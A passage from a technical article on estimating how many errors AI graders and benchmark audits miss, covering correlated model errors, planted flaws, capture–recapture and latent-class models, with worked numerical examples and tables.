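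Models can also catch mistakes that survive a careful expert review. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026) translates the main theorems of 50 papers into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The team wrote the statements by hand over ten months, reviewed each one in depth, and then ran three audits with Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The audits exposed mistakes in 11 of the translations (22%), which people then checked and fixed. For seven other papers, the published theorem lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one. For example, one theorem gives an upper bound containing a logarithm that is zero in a case the paper doesn't exclude, so the theorem is false there.

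The audits found no significant problem with the remaining 32 papers, but some of those translations could still be wrong. Unlike most AI outputs, translations into Lean can be partly checked without relying on anyone's reading. By October 2026, people had submitted computer-checked proofs for 40 of the 50 statements. A false statement can't have such a proof, but a provable statement can still differ from the theorem in the paper.

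### When a flag is not an error

If several models reject a label and agree on the same alternative, the label may well be wrong. *SALUS* (Zhou, Colaco and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with four models that each answer 65% of questions correctly. If their errors were independent, all four would be wrong at most 1.5% of the time.

Real models' errors are not independent. Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, used three models to check MMStar, a benchmark of 1,500 multiple-choice questions about images. On 134 questions, all the models' readable answers agreed with each other but differed from the key. These could be errors in the key, but when two models were both wrong according to the key, they chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with 26% or 27% when the answers were shuffled between questions.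 Nobody reviewed the 134 questions by hand, so Degtiarev and colleagues call them candidates for review.

An early version of their software sometimes copied the answer key into the record of a model's answers, which cut the number of these candidates from 134 to 12. A team that finds few conflicts should check how its software handles missing or unreadable answers.

A stronger model that regrades flagged proofs doesn't always agree with the models that flagged them. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) had three inexpensive models grade 1,000 attempts at olympiad problems. A proof passed only if all three models passed it, and the result differed from the human verdict on 121 proofs. GPT-5.5 regraded 40 of these without seeing the earlier grades, and its verdict matched the human label in 22. The sample is small, and GPT-5.5 can be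 wrong too. Some of the conflicts came from the grading scale. Of the 45 proofs that the models passed and the humans failed, 32 had a human mark of 4 or 5 out of 7, but the models had been told to give only 0, 1, 6 or 7.

The number of confirmed errors also depends on how strict the reviewer is. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited medical notes that AI systems had written from consultations. Reviewing models judged the same 1,295 suspected errors under two instructions, and confirmed 9.3% under the strict one and 79.0% under the lenient one. Two clinicians separately examined 13 important suspected errors that the models had rejected under the strict instruction, and judged all 13 to be real failures. A count of confirmed errors should therefore be reported with the standard used to confirm them.

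### Errors among the unflagged items

The share of flagged items that reviewers confirm as errors doesn't measure the error rate of the whole dataset. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, a model with access to authoritative sources checked 998 flagged questions and found wrong answer keys in 238 (23.8%). The paper doesn't apply this figure to the benchmarks as a whole, because the questions were selected based on disagreement among models.

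Even a very accurate flagging method can miss many errors. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, analysed the answers of 114 models to 19,164 benchmark items. They flagged an item if stronger models seemed more likely than weaker ones to reject its label. To test the method, they had GPT-5.4 combine several strong models' judgments about each item. By this standard, 81% of the 874 flagged items were mislabelled or had no single best answer, compared with 3% of the unflagged ones.

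But 3% of the 18,290 unflagged items is about 550, while 81% of the 874 flagged items is about 710. Reviewing only the flagged items would therefore miss more than 40% of the problems. The analysis also left out 1,685 items on which every generative model gave the same answer, usually the one in the key. Any item whose wrong key matched a mistake common to all these models would be in that group.

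Some models may reproduce wrong labels because they trained on related data. Land and Bikel found one model that agreed with 78% of the labels they had detected as wrong, while similar models agreed with 38%. They couldn't establish the cause, but such a model would be a poor choice for finding errors.

Models may also abstain on the hardest items. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) used models to recalculate the answers in a benchmark of medical calculations. The results implied that at least 27.3% of the benchmark's 1,047 test labels were probably wrong. The models couldn't settle on an answer to another 160 questions, so the count leaves out any errors there.

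Reviewing a random sample that includes unflagged items avoids this problem. Zhou and colleagues did so for BIRD, a benchmark in which models turn questions into database queries. They checked 200 random tasks by hand and found 68 wrong reference queries, or 34%. An expert revision in November 2025 had left 47 of those 68 errors unchanged. Their automated system, which combines evidence from several models, estimated an error rate of 37% for the whole development set. The hand-checked sample makes that estimate much more credible than a count of flags.

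### Planting known flaws

A team can also insert flaws into some outputs and mix these with ordinary ones. Because it knows where the planted flaws are, it can count how many each grader catches and how many both miss. *To Err Is Human* (2025) uses a language model to look for mistakes in published AI papers. People reviewed 316 flagged issues to measure how many were real. That review couldn't measure how many mistakes the model had missed, so the researchers also planted 90 mistakes in 15 papers.

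Let p be the share of planted flaws that both graders miss. If the graders find K natural flaws between them, and they miss natural flaws at the same rate, the estimated number of missed flaws is

Kp/(1 − p).

This formula assumes that the planted flaws are as hard to see as the natural ones. The graders' errors don't have to be independent, because the team observes the shared misses directly. In the example of 1,000 outputs, the graders find 254 flaws and both miss 46. The next table shows how the estimate changes with the mix of planted flaws.

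| Planted flaws | Both graders miss | Estimated missed natural flaws |
|---|---|---|
| **All easy** | 0.25% | less than 1 |
| **Three-quarters easy** | 7.75% | 21 |
| **Half easy, half hard** | 15.25% | 46 |
| **All hard** | 30.25% | 110 |

Only the half-and-half mixture gives the right answer, and the team wouldn't know to choose it. If people model planted flaws only on natural flaws that somebody noticed, the planted ones will probably be too easy to find. A person who tries to hide flaws may make them too hard to find, as the contractors in the code-review study may have done.

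The number of planted flaws also matters. If the team plants 100 with the right mixture and both graders miss 15, the exact 95% interval for p runs from about 9% to 24%. The number of missed natural flaws could then be from about 24 to 78.

In tests, AI reviewers' detection rates vary by field and type of flaw. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.5 with a structured procedure found 81% of the errors planted in machine-learning papers but only 61% of those in astrophysics papers. A detection rate measured in one field may therefore be badly wrong for another.

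Missing information seems particularly hard to notice. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. For each of the seven errors that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information from the paper. Litvak says it is unknown how the planted errors compare with the errors in real papers.

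If a team plants mostly false statements but the real flaws are mostly omissions, it will probably underestimate how many flaws the graders miss. Omissions made up 54% to 86% of the errors in earlier audits of AI-written medical notes that Fox and colleagues compare, but only 23% in their own audit.

Graders in such a test need to report the flaws they found as well as give a verdict. Otherwise, a grader who fails an output because of some other flaw will seem to have caught the planted one. To measure how often both graders fail a sound output, the team would also have to include outputs it already knows are sound.

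### Capture–recapture

Biologists can estimate the number of fish in a lake by tagging one catch and counting the tags in the next. If a tenth of the second catch has tags, the first catch was probably about a tenth of the fish in the lake. The same reasoning can apply to the flaws that two graders find.

Let n₁ and n₂ be the number of flaws each grader found, m the number both found, and F the unknown total. If the second grader is as likely to notice a flaw that the first one found as any other flaw, then m/n₁ = n₂/F, which gives

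F = n₁n₂/m.

In the example of 1,000 outputs, each grader finds 210 flaws on average and both find about 166, so the formula gives an estimate of 266 flaws when there are 300. The graders found 254 between them, so the formula implies that they missed about 12 when they missed 46.

The estimate is too low because the formula assumes that the second grader is as likely to catch any flaw as one that the first grader found. The second grader catches 79% of the flaws that the first one found, since most of these are easy, but only 49% of those that the first one missed. The next table shows the formula's estimates for the four detection patterns from the earlier comparison, in which every grader finds 210 of the 300 flaws.

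| How detection varies | Found by both | Estimated total | Estimated missed | Actually missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Same 30% of flaws invisible to both** | 210 | 210 | 0 | 90 |
| **Same half of the flaws hard for both** | 166 | 266 | 12 | 46 |
| **All flaws equally hard** | 147 | 300 | 27 | 27 |
| **Graders have opposite strengths** | 128 | 344 | 52 | 8 |

In these examples, the formula's estimate of missed flaws falls as the number the graders actually miss rises. The estimate is lowest when both graders miss the same flaws.

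Sorting the flaws by difficulty and estimating the total for each group separately can help. In the example, each grader finds an average of 142.5 easy flaws and both find 135.4, which gives an estimate of 150. Each finds an average of 67.5 hard flaws and both find 30.4, which also gives 150. Both estimates are correct. The team only has to classify the flaws that at least one grader found, perhaps separating invented references from arithmetic mistakes and omissions. This works if flaws of the same type are about equally hard to notice, but no classification can account for flaws that neither grader could ever see.

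With two very different graders, such as a person and a language model, the estimate could be too high or too low, as the table shows, and we can't tell which from the overlap alone. False alarms are easier to handle because if only one grader objects to a sound output, the adjudicator will see it and can remove it from the count.

### Latent-class models

A latent-class model treats the correct verdict on each item as hidden and estimates it from the pattern of graders' verdicts. For pass-or-fail grading, the unknowns are the share of outputs that are flawed and each grader's detection and false-alarm rates. Software searches for the values that make the observed verdicts most likely.

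Dawid and Skene proposed a model of this kind in 1979 to combine patient histories that several doctors had taken. Passonneau and Carpenter used it to label word meanings. In a small example they give, two of three annotators choose category 1, but the model gives that category only an 11% probability because category 1 is rare and the annotator who chose category 2 is the most accurate of the three.

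That calculation assumes the graders' accuracies are known. In practice, the model has to estimate them from the same verdicts, and two graders don't provide enough information. Their verdicts sort the items into four groups: both pass, both fail, and two kinds of disagreement. The groups' shares must add up to 100%, so only three of them are independent. But the model has five unknowns, even if it assumes that the graders' errors are independent among items with the same correct verdict.

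Many answers fit the verdicts in the 1,000-output example exactly. One is that 266 outputs are flawed, each grader catches 79% of the flaws, and there are no false alarms. Another is that 163 outputs are flawed, each grader catches every flaw, and each also fails 5.6% of the sound outputs. Fixing the false-alarm rates at zero leaves three unknowns, and only the first answer, which is the capture–recapture estimate, still fits.

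More data can bring the number of observations up to the number of unknowns.

| Design | Independent observations | Unknowns if errors are conditionally independent |
|---|---|---|
| **Two graders, one set of outputs** | 3 | 5 |
| **Two graders, two sets with different flaw rates** | 6 | 6 |
| **Three graders, one set** | 7 | 7 |
| **Four graders, one set** | 15 | 9 |

Hui and Walter published the two-set design in 1980 for medical tests used in two populations. An AI project could use the outputs of two models as its two sets. But the method assumes that each grader has the same detection and false-alarm rates in both sets, which may be false if one model's flaws are subtler than the other's.

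Even when that assumption holds, shared difficulty can make the estimate wrong. Suppose the second set also has 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are flawed, with the same even mixture of easy and hard flaws. The model fits the expected verdicts in both sets perfectly, but it estimates that the first set has 266 flaws. The perfect fit is not evidence of accuracy, because the model has as many unknowns as observations.

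A third grader can make the estimate worse. Suppose a third person with the same detection rates grades the original 1,000 outputs. The model now estimates that only 223 are flawed, that each grader catches 86% of the flaws, and that each wrongly flags 2.3% of the sound outputs. In reality, 300 are flawed and no grader flags a sound output. Often only one grader catches a hard flaw, and the model counts many of these catches as false alarms. If all the flaws had been equally hard, the same calculation would have given the correct total of 300.

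An adjudicator could find that the lone objections were justified. If the team then fixed the false-alarm rate at zero, the best-fitting estimate would rise to about 279. That would still imply that all three graders had missed only about four flaws, when they had actually missed 25.

Passonneau and Carpenter describe this kind of dependence in a real project, where annotators marking names in text tended to miss the same hard-to-identify ones. A more complex model can allow for such dependence, but it adds unknowns, and three graders provide no extra observations for estimating them. Four graders make some testing of the assumption of independence possible, although the FDA's caution about models without a reference standard still applies.

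Latent-class models can still help decide which graders to trust or which items to review. Zhou and colleagues' system includes a related model that learns from patterns of agreement how reliable different signals are. On 298 tasks with hand-checked labels, the full system detected errors somewhat better than a majority vote, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.92 against 0.89. They needed the hand-checked labels to measure this improvement.
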